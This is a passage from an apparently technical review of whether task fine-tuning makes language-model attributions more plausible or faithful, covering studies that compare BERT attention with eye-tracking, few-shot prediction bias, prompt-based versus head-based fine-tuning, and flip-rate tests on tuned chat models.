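| BERT-large, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| BERT-base, last-layer average | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large, last-layer average | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not significantly change the correlations. This is clearly true for attention flow. The last-layer averages were weak throughout and mostly fell, but the BERT-base average rose from 0.12 to 0.23 on a subset of 48 relation sentences, so the direction of the changes is weak evidence.

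The flow figures may not settle whether fine-tuning moves attention closer to what people read, for two reasons. The first is that flow was insensitive in the toy example. The second is that flow computed from BERT-base's first, sixth and last layers gave nearly the same correlations with reading time on sentiment (0.63, 0.61 and 0.63). Whatever matches reading time is therefore already present after one layer, and changes near the top can hardly add to it or remove it. Brandl and colleagues suggest that the narrowest-pipe rule explains why the choice of layer matters so little.

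The other reason is that the sentiment models were trained with a very low learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, so their weights may not have changed much. The rate was 10⁻⁶ for BERT-base and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for BERT-large, at most a twentieth of the rates BERT's developers recommended. This can't be the whole explanation, since the relation models used a rate of 10⁻⁵ and showed the same lack of change.

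### Reading time is not a rationale

People look longer at words that are long, rare or hard to predict, whatever they are reading for. Brandl and colleagues included two comparisons that show how much of the correlation this tendency could explain. The E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements from cognitive psychology, predicts reading time without any information about the task. Its predictions correlated with human reading at 0.67 on sentiment and 0.56 on relations. Ranking words by their rarity in a large collection of English gave 0.64 and 0.46. Rarity doesn't depend on the task either, but on sentiment it matched the readers as well as BERT did.

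The 48 relation sentences are useful here because people read them twice, once normally and once for the task. The two sets of reading times had a correlation of 0.72, so the task did affect where people looked. Untuned BERT-base's attention flow correlated more strongly with normal reading (0.69) than with task reading (0.62). After fine-tuning, the correlation with task reading was 0.61, when it should have risen if fine-tuning had taught the model to attend as people do for the task.

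This is better evidence than the main comparison, though it comes from few sentences. Reading times mostly reflect reading effort, so a model could learn which words matter for the task while the correlation between its attention and reading times barely rises. A sharper test would take the difference between the two sets of reading times, which removes most of the effect of word length and rarity, and check whether fine-tuning changes a word's attention in the same direction.

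### Adding the words back

Brandl and colleagues also tested how well each ranking picks out words that matter for the task. In a reversed version of input reduction, they started from an empty input and added words in order of their score, measuring the probability that a fine-tuned BERT gave to the correct label. A good ranking raises this probability after only a few words are added.

Rankings from two small models did best, beating attention flow from every transformer. One model was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, and the other had a single layer of attention. Both used pre-trained word vectors, but the researchers trained everything else from scratch on the task. Human reading time came just behind the small models on the relation task. On sentiment, reading time did about as well as the E-Z Reader.

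Adding words in order of rarity did worse than adding them at random, even though rarity matches human reading time as well as BERT's attention flow does. So a ranking can match reading time and still be useless for finding the words that decide the label. This is probably the strongest reason not to judge explanations by the gaze result.

As a possible reason for the small models' success, Brandl and colleagues point to entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread over the words. If a word's share of the total score is pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. An entropy of H bits is as spread out as equal scores on 2ᴴ words. On sentiment, the figures were:

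| Word scores | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally scored words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All words equal | 4.09 | 17 |
| BERT attention flow | 3.57 | 12 |
| Human reading time | 3.44 | 11 |
| Convolutional network | 2.93 | 8 |
| Small attention model | 2.16 | 4 to 5 |

Concentrated scores and good rankings went together here, but low entropy alone can't explain the good rankings. Squaring every score lowers the entropy without changing the order of the words, and the test uses only the order. A likelier explanation is that the small models' scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output for a label, whereas attention flow isn't tied to any label. The experiment changed the model and the scoring method together, so separating their effects would require relevance scores from BERT before and after fine-tuning.

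### What unchanged attention leaves open

Attention produces a weighted sum, Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight on word j and vⱼ is a vector computed from that word's representation. Fine-tuning can change vⱼ, the later layers and the classification head without changing αⱼ. If "good" has a weight of 0.3 and training raises the effect of its vector on the positive logit from 0 to 2, its contribution rises from 0 to 0.6, but a plot of the attention weights stays the same. The gradient does change, and Fayyaz and colleagues found gains in gradient-based attributions after fine-tuning chat models.

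Large changes in attention can also have little effect on the output. When Kovaleva and colleagues made all the attention weights in a head equal, some of the fine-tuned models got better at their task. Doing this to every head in the first layer raised the score on one small inference dataset by 3.2 points.

### Reasons taken from editors' deletions

The words that made a person choose the label would be a better target than reading time. Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, found such words in scientific papers that professional editors had corrected. The task is to predict whether a sentence needs editing. If an editor changes "descripted" to "described", the misspelled word is the reason. If an editor only deletes words, as with "must note that we" in "However, we must note that we still have no means of deciding", the deleted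 words are the reason. This gave them 1,321 spelling errors and 6,741 deletions without asking anyone to highlight words afterwards.

They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on academic papers. They scored words by last-layer attention from the starting marker or by Input×Gradient. Their measure is roughly one divided by the average rank of the editor's words, and a perfect score is 1.

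| Model and type of edit | Attention | Input×Gradient | Input×Gradient, size only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, spelling | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, spelling | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| SciBERT, spelling | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, deletion | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| SciBERT, deletion | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Last-layer attention was consistently more plausible than gradients, even though Brandl and colleagues found almost no match between attention in that layer and reading time. RoBERTa had five times as much pre-training as BERT on ten times as much text, but its attention was no more plausible on spelling errors. SciBERT was the best of the three at classifying those sentences, but its attention was less plausible. Stevens and Su suspect that SciBERT detects errors in earlier layers, where its attention did focus strongly on misspellings.

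The spelling scores may somewhat overstate how well attention does. These models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and Stevens and Su add up the attention on all the pieces, so a misspelled word can score highly just because it has more pieces. This problem affects the deletions less, and attention's lead was at least as clear there.

Stevens and Su tested only fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning helped. Any model that has learned to predict text gives misspelled words a low probability, so an untuned BERT might have attended to them as well. Running the same attention measure on the three untuned encoders would be an easy way to find out.

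### Larger models

Most comparisons with larger models concern instruction tuning rather than training on one task. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA, a base model, with two instruction-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. They fitted a weighted combination of each layer's attention heads to readers' backward eye movements, then divided the fit by how well the average reader predicts an individual reader. For native speakers and 13-billion-parameter models, the best layer reached 55.7% for LLaMA, 55.1% for Alpaca and 54.3% for Vicuna.

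In a 2025 follow-up with 50 native speakers, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues found no difference between base and tuned models of the same size. Larger models fitted the human reading data better, up to 65 billion weights. In both studies, people read science articles without a labelling task, and the models received plain sentences. When the researchers put a request such as "Please translate this sentence into German:" before the text, attention shifted more in Alpaca and Vicuna than in LLaMA. Instruction tuning had therefore changed attention, but the comparison with ordinary reading did not show the change.

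The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiment is *OASST-ETC Dataset*, by Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025). They tracked the eyes of 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. Attention in the base version of Llama 3.1 generally correlated more strongly with reading time than attention in its instruction-tuned version or in a reward model, which developers train to predict such choices, built on Llama 3.1.

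In that comparison, the models received each answer without the question, which is an odd input for a reward model. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues included the question, the reward models' attention came closer to the readers'. They did not add the question for the base model, so its advantage might shrink or disappear with a fairer input. The newest models in these studies date from 2024. The method also needs access to attention weights, which developers of closed models don't release.

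## How much labelled data does fine-tuning need before its explanations improve?

In tests on film reviews, BERT with a new task head needed somewhere between 9 and 100 labelled examples before its explanations picked out words like "good" and "bad". Its accuracy began to rise sooner, so for a while the model beat chance for reasons that had little to do with sentiment.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the base-sized BERT and RoBERTa models on between 0 and 1% of a dataset and explained the predictions along the way. The tasks were sentiment analysis, natural language inference and paraphrase detection. For each task, they trained on one dataset and tested on that dataset and a second one.

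The researchers first compared four attribution methods by comprehensiveness, averaged over deletions of one to ten words. Sampled Shapley values scored highest in all twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. For BERT on film reviews, they scored 0.41, and no other method scored above 0.09. The researchers used Shapley values from then on. They ran this comparison only on models fine-tuned with 1% of the data, so it's less certain how faithful Shapley values are for models fine-tuned on less.

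### Accuracy rises before the reasons make sense

A classifier can reach 50% on two balanced classes by guessing well half the time or by giving every text the same label. Chen and colleagues separate these cases with a measure called prediction bias:

PB = | (T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ + T₂) − (D₁ − D₂)/(D₁ + D₂) |

T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of times the model predicts its most common and least common label. D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of test examples that have those labels. If 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive and a model labels 700 of the 1,000 as positive, its bias is 0.4. The maximum bias is 1 on balanced data and 2 on very unbalanced data. A model with zero bias can still be inaccurate, since coin flips would also score about zero.

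These are the results on IMDB, a set of film reviews, averaged over five runs:

| Labelled reviews | BERT accuracy | BERT bias | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.73% | 0.97 | 50.17% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 60.31% | 0.41 | 58.11% | 0.61 |
| about 20 | 70.76% | 0.13 | 78.58% | 0.10 |
| about 100 | 84.71% | 0.05 | 89.56% | 0.01 |
| about 200 | 85.46% | 0.05 | 90.34% | 0.01 |

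To see which words lay behind the predictions, Chen and colleagues explained 1,000 test reviews, took the ten highest-scoring words from each and pooled them. They then computed the local mutual information (LMI) between a word w and a predicted label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is the share of the pool made up of word w from reviews with predicted label y, p(y | w) is the share of w's appearances that come from those reviews, and p(y) is the share of the pool that comes from them. The logarithm is large when a word is strongly associated with one label, and the factor in front gives more weight to common words.

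In an invented example, a pool of 10,000 words is split evenly between the labels. If "bad" appears 100 times, 90 of them in reviews that the model classified as negative, its LMI with that label is 0.009 × log(1.8), or about 0.005. If "the" appears 1,000 times, 600 of them in such reviews, its LMI is 0.06 × log(1.2), or about 0.011. A common word that leans slightly toward a label can therefore outrank a rarer word that leans strongly toward it, so the lists will probably contain some filler.

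With nine labelled reviews, BERT's top words for the negative label were still frequent words unrelated to sentiment. With about 100, they included "bad", "worst", "terrible", "stupid" and "boring", and the positive list included "great", "good" and "love" along with punctuation. LMI favours common words equally in both cases, so that bias can't explain the change. Chen and colleagues give no word lists for 20 reviews, where accuracy had already passed 70%, so the change could have happened anywhere between nine and about 100 reviews.

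The explanations after fine-tuning on nine reviews may still have been faithful, since the model may really have relied on frequent words. The extra labels improved the explanations by leading the model to base its predictions on better evidence.

Pre-training probably supplied much of that improvement. Chen and colleagues took the same BERT, tuned on about 100 film reviews, and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. Its top negative words included "rude" and its top positive words included "friendly". The film reviews contain little evidence about rude or friendly staff, so the model more likely learned from the labels which of its existing distinctions the task needed.

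### The untuned model's bias

Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models have a strong prediction bias before fine-tuning. They don't say how they initialised the task head before training on any examples, but they took both models from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Fine-tuning a pretrained model*, loading BERT for classification replaces the pre-training head with one that has random weights. The untuned classifier therefore almost certainly had a random head, so its attributions would explain an arbitrary direction in the model's representations.

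A random head can also produce the bias. For two labels, the prediction depends on the sign of (w₁ − w₂)·h(x). Write h(x) as m + d(x), where m is the average over all texts and d(x) is what distinguishes this one. Then

(w₁ − w₂)·h(x) = (w₁ − w₂)·m + (w₁ − w₂)·d(x)

The first term is the same for every text. If the encoder represents different texts similarly, that term usually determines the sign, and the model gives nearly every text the same label. Which label it gives depends on the random weights.

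Even an untrained network can have such a bias. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that a network's structure alone can make it assign every input to the same class. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) adds that this initial bias can leave subtler biases after training.

RoBERTa's results fit this account. With no training examples, its accuracy was 36.84% on pairs of Quora questions and 18.93% on pairs of tweets. These are exactly the shares of paraphrases in the two test sets, because RoBERTa called every pair a paraphrase. On each of the other four datasets, it also gave every text the same label.

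If five independent random heads each gave every text a single label, the chance that all five would choose the same label in each of the three tasks would be about 1 in 20,000. The zero-example results therefore probably come from one random head per task, reused each time, and provide little evidence about BERT or RoBERTa in general.

The word lists at zero labelled examples are weak evidence for a similar reason. A bias of 0.97 means that BERT labelled only about 1.3% of reviews negative, so its list for that label comes from roughly 13 of the 1,000 explained reviews. The list includes "capitalism", "lynch" and word fragments, as one might expect from such a small sample.

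After fine-tuning on nine reviews, the head may still have been close to its random initial weights, which would make the attributions partly arbitrary too. With batches of eight, nine reviews give two updates per pass through the data, and the learning rate was only 10⁻⁵.

### Word lists work less well for inference

BERT fine-tuned on 0.5% of the SNLI training data, about 2,750 pairs, reached 77.63% accuracy. Its top words for contradiction were still mostly words like "the", "a", "in" and "at". Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model predicts for pathological reasons, but the evidence is weaker than for sentiment.

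An inference label usually depends on a relation between words. In the soccer pair, "five" conflicts with "ten", and in another contradiction "sleeping" might conflict with "running". A model that found the right pair of words every time would pick different words for different inputs, and none of them would be common enough to reach the top of a pooled list. Chen and colleagues also kept six words from each SNLI input, which averages 14 words, so an explanation with only two relevant words still added four others to the pool.

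A second dataset, MNLI, is a more informative test because it poses the same task with more varied texts. BERT tuned on about 275 SNLI pairs scored 63.20% on SNLI with a bias of only 0.08, but 37.58% on MNLI with a bias of 0.95. Little of what it had learned from those labels transferred. With about 2,750 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose to 55.37%, but the bias was still 0.45.

### The same labels, different layers

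Factors other than the number of labels also matter. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) gave BERT the same 3,864 training sentences each time and varied which layers could change. They wrote each sentence in a female, a male and a non-binary version that differed only in words such as "she", "he" and "they", and the model had to identify the version. Only the altered words carry information about the label, so they could measure the share of each attribution that fell on those words.

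On the version of the data in which all gender-related words change, every trained BERT had an accuracy between 98.7% and 99.8%. The explanations were more accurate when training changed the head and the embeddings (the vectors that first represent each word) than when it changed the head alone. Tuning the attention layers as well made the explanations less accurate. For one example sentence, Input×Gradient gave a high score to "she" for a model with retrained embeddings and to the name "Bella" for a model with all parts tuned.

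This standard compares the attribution with the data, not with the model's behaviour. If a model learns to use "Bella" even though the name doesn't help, a faithful attribution would score lower. Still, two models with nearly the same accuracy and the same training labels can have explanations of quite different quality, so accuracy doesn't reliably show when the explanations are good enough.

### A prompt in place of a new head

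A randomly initialised head is a poor starting point when there are only eight labelled examples. The alternative is to keep the language-modelling head and fine-tune the model to fill a gap with a label word. Zhou and colleagues compared explanations from both kinds of model, using BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. They trained on six amounts of data, from 8 examples to the full sets of about 11,800 tweets and 549,367 e-SNLI pairs. For tweets, the main template added "It was" and a gap after the text, to be filled with "great" or "terrible".

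With the two smallest training sets, explanations from the prompt-based models matched human rationales significantly better than those from the head-based models. Zhou and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together to check whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. They found H = 73.86 for tweets and H = 29.24 for e-SNLI, with p below 0.001 for both. H measures how clear a difference is, not how large. With the two largest training sets, the head-based models tended to score higher, but the difference wasn't significant.

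Chance scores were 0.436 for tweets and 0.476 for e-SNLI. Zhou and colleagues describe the prompt-based scores as considerably higher than chance, even with little data. On e-SNLI, however, the averages stayed below or close to 0.60 at every data size, so no method came near full agreement with people.

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of doing task-specific fine-tuning, so their experiment can't show whether fine-tuning works better than leaving the model unchanged. They sometimes describe the result as prompting against fine-tuning, which is misleading because they fine-tuned the prompt-based encoders too. Two of their three prompting methods changed every weight, and the third, BitFit, changed only the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds to its output. The smallest training set had eight examples, and they didn't test the prompts without any training.

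### Faithfulness gives a different ranking

To measure faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with those the explanation scored highest, and recorded task performance at each step. They divided the area under the performance curve by its largest possible value, then subtracted the score obtained by masking the human-marked words first. Lower scores are better, and zero means that masking by the explanation's ranking hurts performance as much as masking the human-marked words first.

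By this measure, Shapley-value explanations of head-based models were more faithful than explanations of prompt-based models at every data size. Attention-based explanations of prompt-based models were the least faithful. So although prompt-based models gave more plausible explanations when there were few labels, those explanations were not more faithful.

The comparison is hard to interpret for the smallest training sets. Masking can barely lower the performance of a model that is already close to chance, so its curve is nearly flat whichever words the researchers mask, and the difference from the human rationale is near zero. A poor head-based model could therefore look more faithful than a better prompt-based one. Unlike the flip rate, this measure also depends on the correct labels, so a mask that corrects a wrong prediction counts against the explanation.

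They also tried Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, with eight worked examples in its prompt and no weight updates. They compared it with RoBERTa-large, whose bias terms they had tuned on eight examples. Each score comes from 100 test inputs.

| Task | Model | Plausibility: attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley | Faithfulness: attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
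| Tweets | RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets | Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI | RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| e-SNLI | Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Shapley values were best in all four comparisons for Vicuna but in none for RoBERTa, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that they consistently beat the other two methods holds only for Vicuna. Several of the RoBERTa gaps are only 0.01, too small to mean much with 100 inputs. Vicuna's attention scored below chance on e-SNLI.

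The best Vicuna explanations were about as plausible as the best RoBERTa ones, so examples in a prompt may be able to replace a small amount of task-specific fine-tuning. The models differ in too many ways to support a stronger conclusion. Some of Vicuna's attributions may also not concern a label, because when it answered with something other than a label word, the researchers explained the first token of its output.

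### How many examples a prompt saves

Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompt-based models give more plausible explanations with little data because they learn the task faster. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured this difference in speed, though only for accuracy. They fine-tuned one version of RoBERTa-large with a prompt and another with a new head, using increasing amounts of data. For each level of accuracy that both versions reached, they counted how many more examples the head-based version needed, then averaged these differences.

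A prompt was worth about 3,500 labelled examples on MNLI; 752 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions; and 282 on RTE, a smaller inference dataset. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the figure was −424, meaning the prompt did worse than a new head. The MNLI figure is an average that includes high levels of accuracy, where each further point takes a lot of data, so it doesn't mean that a prompt and eight labels equal 3,508 labels.

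Le Scao and Rush also replaced the label words with random first names, which have no connection to the task until training gives them one. On MNLI, the prompt with names still saved about 3,350 examples compared with a new head, and sensible label words saved only about 150 more, which is within the margin of error. On CB, an inference dataset with only 250 examples, sensible words accounted for 78 of the 90 examples saved. The choice of label words therefore matters most when labelled data is scarce, and with more data the advantage comes mainly from the template and the pre-trained head.

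This may be how the results of Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues fit together. A new head starts from arbitrary weights that the first few labels have to correct, and accuracy can rise while "the" and "and" are still marked as the important words. With a prompt, the language-modelling head already has suitable vectors for "great" and "terrible", so training starts from a better point. Prompt-based explanations should then be better with 8 or 32 examples, and the gap should close with more labels, as Zhou and colleagues found.

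This remains an inference, because nobody in these experiments tracked which words were important in a prompt-based model as labels were added. The training also differed. Zhou and colleagues made 30 training passes over their smallest sets and chose among learning rates of up to 5 × 10⁻⁴, so their head-based models probably moved further from their random starting point than BERT did when trained on nine film reviews. The most useful experiment still to be done would compare explanations for prompt-based and head-based versions of the same encoder at 0, 8, 20, 50 and 100 labels.

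### More labels can teach a worse reason

Training can even worsen a prompt-based model's reasons for its answers. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For instance, "The managers near the scientist resigned" contains every word of "The scientist resigned" but doesn't entail it.

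| Model | MNLI | HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt, no training | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Prompt, 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| Prompt, 512 per label, with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| New head, 512 per label | 81.4% | 52.6% |

The columns aren't comparable because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, but the fall within HANS is clear. The model had learned to predict entailment from word overlap, so on the pairs that share words in any order, its accuracy reached 100% for those with entailment and dropped below 10% for those without.

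The penalty in the third row keeps the weights θᵢ near their pre-trained values θᵢ*. Utama and colleagues minimise

α·L + (1 − α)·(λ/2)·Σᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L is the usual loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α balances the two parts. This recovered about two-thirds of the loss on HANS and cost 1.6 points on MNLI.

Utama and colleagues didn't compute explanations, but the shortcut would be hard to detect from a plausibility score. When one sentence entails another, people often highlight the words the two share. The attributions of a model that only checks for shared words would fall on those same words, and could match the human rationale well. Comparing the model's explanations on pairs like the one about the managers, where the overlap is misleading, would better test whether the extra labels had improved the basis for its predictions.

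## What changes when a chat model is fine-tuned on the task it explains?

In a 2024 experiment on three small chat models, task-specific fine-tuning usually brought attributions closer to human rationales. It barely improved the word lists that the models wrote themselves, and it made one model's lists much worse. Its effect on faithfulness is harder to judge because the training also changed how the masking test behaved.

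Fayyaz and colleagues provide the most direct comparison available of chat models before and after fine-tuning on a task. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all instruction-tuned ("untuned" below means not yet trained on the task). For each dataset, they trained LoRA matrices with an inner dimension of 32 on 5,000 labelled examples. They made ten passes through the data with 64 examples per update, or about 780 updates.

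The experiments used two kinds of prompt. The classification prompt tells the model to answer with exactly one label word. Fine-tuning used only this prompt, and the attention, saliency and Input×Gradient attributions also start from it. The explanation prompt states the label and tells the model to list the most important words. Training on labels can therefore change the attributions directly, but the written lists only as a side effect.

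### Better attributions, worse lists

These are the F1 scores on e-SNLI, in percent, before and after fine-tuning. Every method had to pick as many words as people had marked, and random picks score 26.54.

| Model | Prompted list | Attention | Saliency | Input×Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 40.08 → 35.29 | 36.26 → 42.14 | 46.46 → 49.69 | 40.45 → 42.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.65 → 44.33 | 31.65 → 32.90 | 34.92 → 46.56 | 35.43 → 46.38 |
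| Llama-3-8B | 43.07 → 30.03 | 28.67 → 28.60 | 41.42 → 44.62 | 44.59 → 49.22 |

Both gradient methods improved for every model after fine-tuning, most for Llama-2, whose saliency scores had been only 8 points above chance. The models were trained on labels alone, without human rationales. In one test pair, people had marked "dog" and "cat", and the tuned Llama-2 gave those words high scores.

The gains were smaller on FEVER, where random picks score 33.90. Llama-2's saliency score rose from 30.52, below chance, to 38.52, but Llama-3's Input×Gradient score rose only about one point. On MedicalBios, the saliency score rose by 6.15 points for Mistral and fell by 2.37 for Llama-2.

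All the prompted lists scored below chance on FEVER, before and after tuning. The cause may lie more in the human rationales than in the models. For a claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates took place in Alton, the human rationale is "Alton", "on", "October" and "15", and a model that lists the most important words is unlikely to include "on".

Prompted lists did much better on MedicalBios. Llama-3's scored 59.99 before tuning and 59.76 after, about 13 points above the best attribution from the tuned model. Fayyaz and colleagues' general preference for attributions therefore depends on the dataset, and Brandl and Eberle found prompted lists closer to human rationales than attributions on other texts. Without tuning, GPT-4 Turbo wrote lists that scored 52.53 on e-SNLI, 43.23 on FEVER and 60.77 on MedicalBios, higher than the tuned models scored with any method. On plausibility alone, using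 a stronger model seems to have helped more than fine-tuning a weaker one on the task.

### Does accuracy drive the improvement?

Fayyaz and colleagues also repeated the measurements after each epoch of fine-tuning and correlated F1 with accuracy. On FEVER, the correlation for Input×Gradient was 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. For prompted lists, the sign varied even within one model, with Llama-3's correlation at −0.90 on e-SNLI and 0.86 on FEVER.

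Such figures are weak evidence of causation, because each comes from a single training run and any quantity that changes steadily over ten epochs will correlate with accuracy.

A high correlation can also occur with a small effect. Mistral has a correlation of 0.97 with a gain of 2.85 points, and Llama-3 has a correlation of 0.70 with a gain of 1.04 points.

Another complication is that these explanations justify the correct label, which untuned Mistral predicted for only 31% of the e-SNLI pairs. For the other 69%, its attributions explain a label it didn't predict. After tuning, the model predicts the correct label more often, which may account for part of the improvement in F1.

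The prompted lists have the opposite problem. A model told that the soccer pair is a contradiction and asked which words matter can find "five" and "ten" by reading comprehension, even if it would have classified the pair wrongly. Untuned Llama-2's lists scored 45.65, although it classified with only 37.67% accuracy, close to the one-in-three rate of guessing. A plausible list is therefore poor evidence that the model can do the task, let alone that it used those words.

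Llama-3 may have fallen from 43.07 to 30.03 because it lost the ability to follow the explanation prompt. *TLRD* (2026) describes a similar collapse in models tuned only on labels. When asked to explain, they often gave malformed output or just a label, and the explanations they did give were shallow. Having to explain also made their predictions worse, and Gemma 3-12B's score on one dataset dropped below its zero-shot level. Losing the ability to follow the prompt can't fully explain Llama-3's fall, because its lists on FEVER improved by 3.82 points after the same kind of training.

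### A model that always gives the same answer

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues measured flip rates, this time using explanations of the model's own prediction. For comparison, they also masked random words, the human rationale and the whole input. These are the flip rates on e-SNLI, in percent:

| Model | Prompted list | Saliency | Random words | Human rationale | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
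| Mistral-7B, untuned | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 16.33 | 50.00 | 27.00 | 50.00 | 68.67 |
| Llama-2-7B, untuned | 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 33.00 | 46.67 | 26.67 | 50.00 | 57.33 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 15.33 | 22.00 | 18.00 | 24.00 | 79.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 22.33 | 45.00 | 28.33 | 51.00 | 81.33 |

Saliency's flip rate for Mistral rose from 0% to 50% after fine-tuning. Masking the entire input had not changed any of the untuned model's predictions, so no choice of words could have scored well. The rise therefore doesn't show that saliency's explanations improved, since the 0% didn't measure their quality.

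The last column is a check on the test. If a fully masked input always gets the same label c, masking everything flips exactly the inputs that the model originally labeled something else. A rate of 0% then means the model gave every input the label c. Mistral's 31% accuracy would be the share of test pairs for which c is correct.

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the low flip rates to this label bias, and suggest that it explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks. Those studies often left out misclassified examples, which can make up more than half of a dataset. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always answers "entailment" is right on every entailment pair and its answer still won't flip.

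Label bias doesn't explain untuned Llama-3's low scores. The model answered "entailment" on more than 80% of the pairs and was only 38% accurate, but masking everything flipped 79% of its predictions. The test can therefore still respond when a model heavily favors one label, as long as the model gives a different answer once the words are masked. Saliency beat random words by just 4 points and the human rationale beat them by 6, so the untuned model's answers seem to have depended more on the presence of text than on any particular words in it.

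Llama-3 is the most useful of the three cases because masking everything flipped almost the same share of its predictions before and after tuning. Tuning therefore didn't make the test start working, yet saliency's margin over random words still grew from 4.00 to 16.67 points.

### The human words as a fixed point

The margin of the human rationale also grew, from 6.00 to 22.67 points. Both tests used the same human-marked words, so a better explanation can't account for that increase. The model must have come to depend more on the words that people consider relevant.

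A flip rate could rise after fine-tuning for three reasons, which the rows of the table help to distinguish. If masking everything goes from flipping no predictions to flipping most of them, as with Mistral and Llama-2, the test has begun to work. If the human rationale's margin over random words grows while the mask-everything rate stays the same, the model has changed what it relies on. If the explanation itself had improved, the new list would include the decisive words more reliably than the old list did, in the same model.

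Fayyaz and colleagues' results don't isolate that last effect, but a simple swap would. One could mask the words that saliency picked out in the untuned model and test the tuned model on the masked text. If this flips as many of the tuned model's predictions as masking the words picked out after tuning, fine-tuning has improved the model but not the explanation. Testing the untuned model with the tuned model's words masked would also be informative for Llama-3, because its untuned version responds to masks.

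*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues for explaining the change itself. One of its methods subtracts the Integrated Gradients scores of the original model from those of the tuned model:

Δᵢ = sᵢ(tuned) − sᵢ(untuned)

In its example, "headache" had the highest score in the tuned model, but "mild" had gained the most and came first in all three training runs. Explaining the tuned model alone would have identified the wrong word as the one most affected by training. The subtraction is itself an attribution, so it would need its own test of faithfulness.

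### Lists that do worse than random words

After fine-tuning, saliency and Input×Gradient flipped more predictions than prompted lists did for all three models on all three datasets, with one exception. For Llama-3 on MedicalBios, saliency flipped slightly fewer. On e-SNLI, the prompted lists from fine-tuned Mistral and Llama-3 did worse than random words, by 10.67 and 6.00 points respectively.

Part of this gap may come from the number of words masked. Fayyaz and colleagues capped each method at the number of words that people had marked. Random selection always reaches that cap, but a chat model can return fewer words, repeat one or name one that isn't in the input. Fewer words may therefore have been masked for the prompted lists, and a fairer baseline would mask the same number at random for each list.

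The comparison with random words also matters on FEVER. After tuning, saliency's flip rate for Mistral fell from 14.97% to 12.33%, but the rate for random words fell further, from 12.24% to 5.00%, so saliency's margin over random words rose from 2.73 to 7.33 points. Llama-2's margin also rose, from 1.00 to 5.33 points, but Llama-3's fell from 5.00 to 3.66.

The mask-everything row for FEVER is puzzling. Its values are 1.70% for untuned Mistral, 0% for Llama-2 and 1.33% for Llama-3, which would normally mean that each model gave nearly every claim the same label. FEVER has only two labels, so each model's accuracy should then be close to the share of claims with one label or the other. Those two shares add up to 100%, but the accuracies are 62.00%, 45.33% and 70.33%, and no such pair of shares is close to all three.

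The mask may have covered the evidence but left the claim. The explanation prompt limits the models to words from the evidence, and masking the human rationale gave exactly the same flip rates as masking everything. If so, the untuned models may have ignored the evidence and judged each claim from memory or by its wording, which is a different failure from label collapse.

### Why a good model can be harder to flip

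On MedicalBios, the untuned models already did well, and tuning lowered most of the flip rates:

| Model | Prompted list | Saliency | Random words | Human rationale | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
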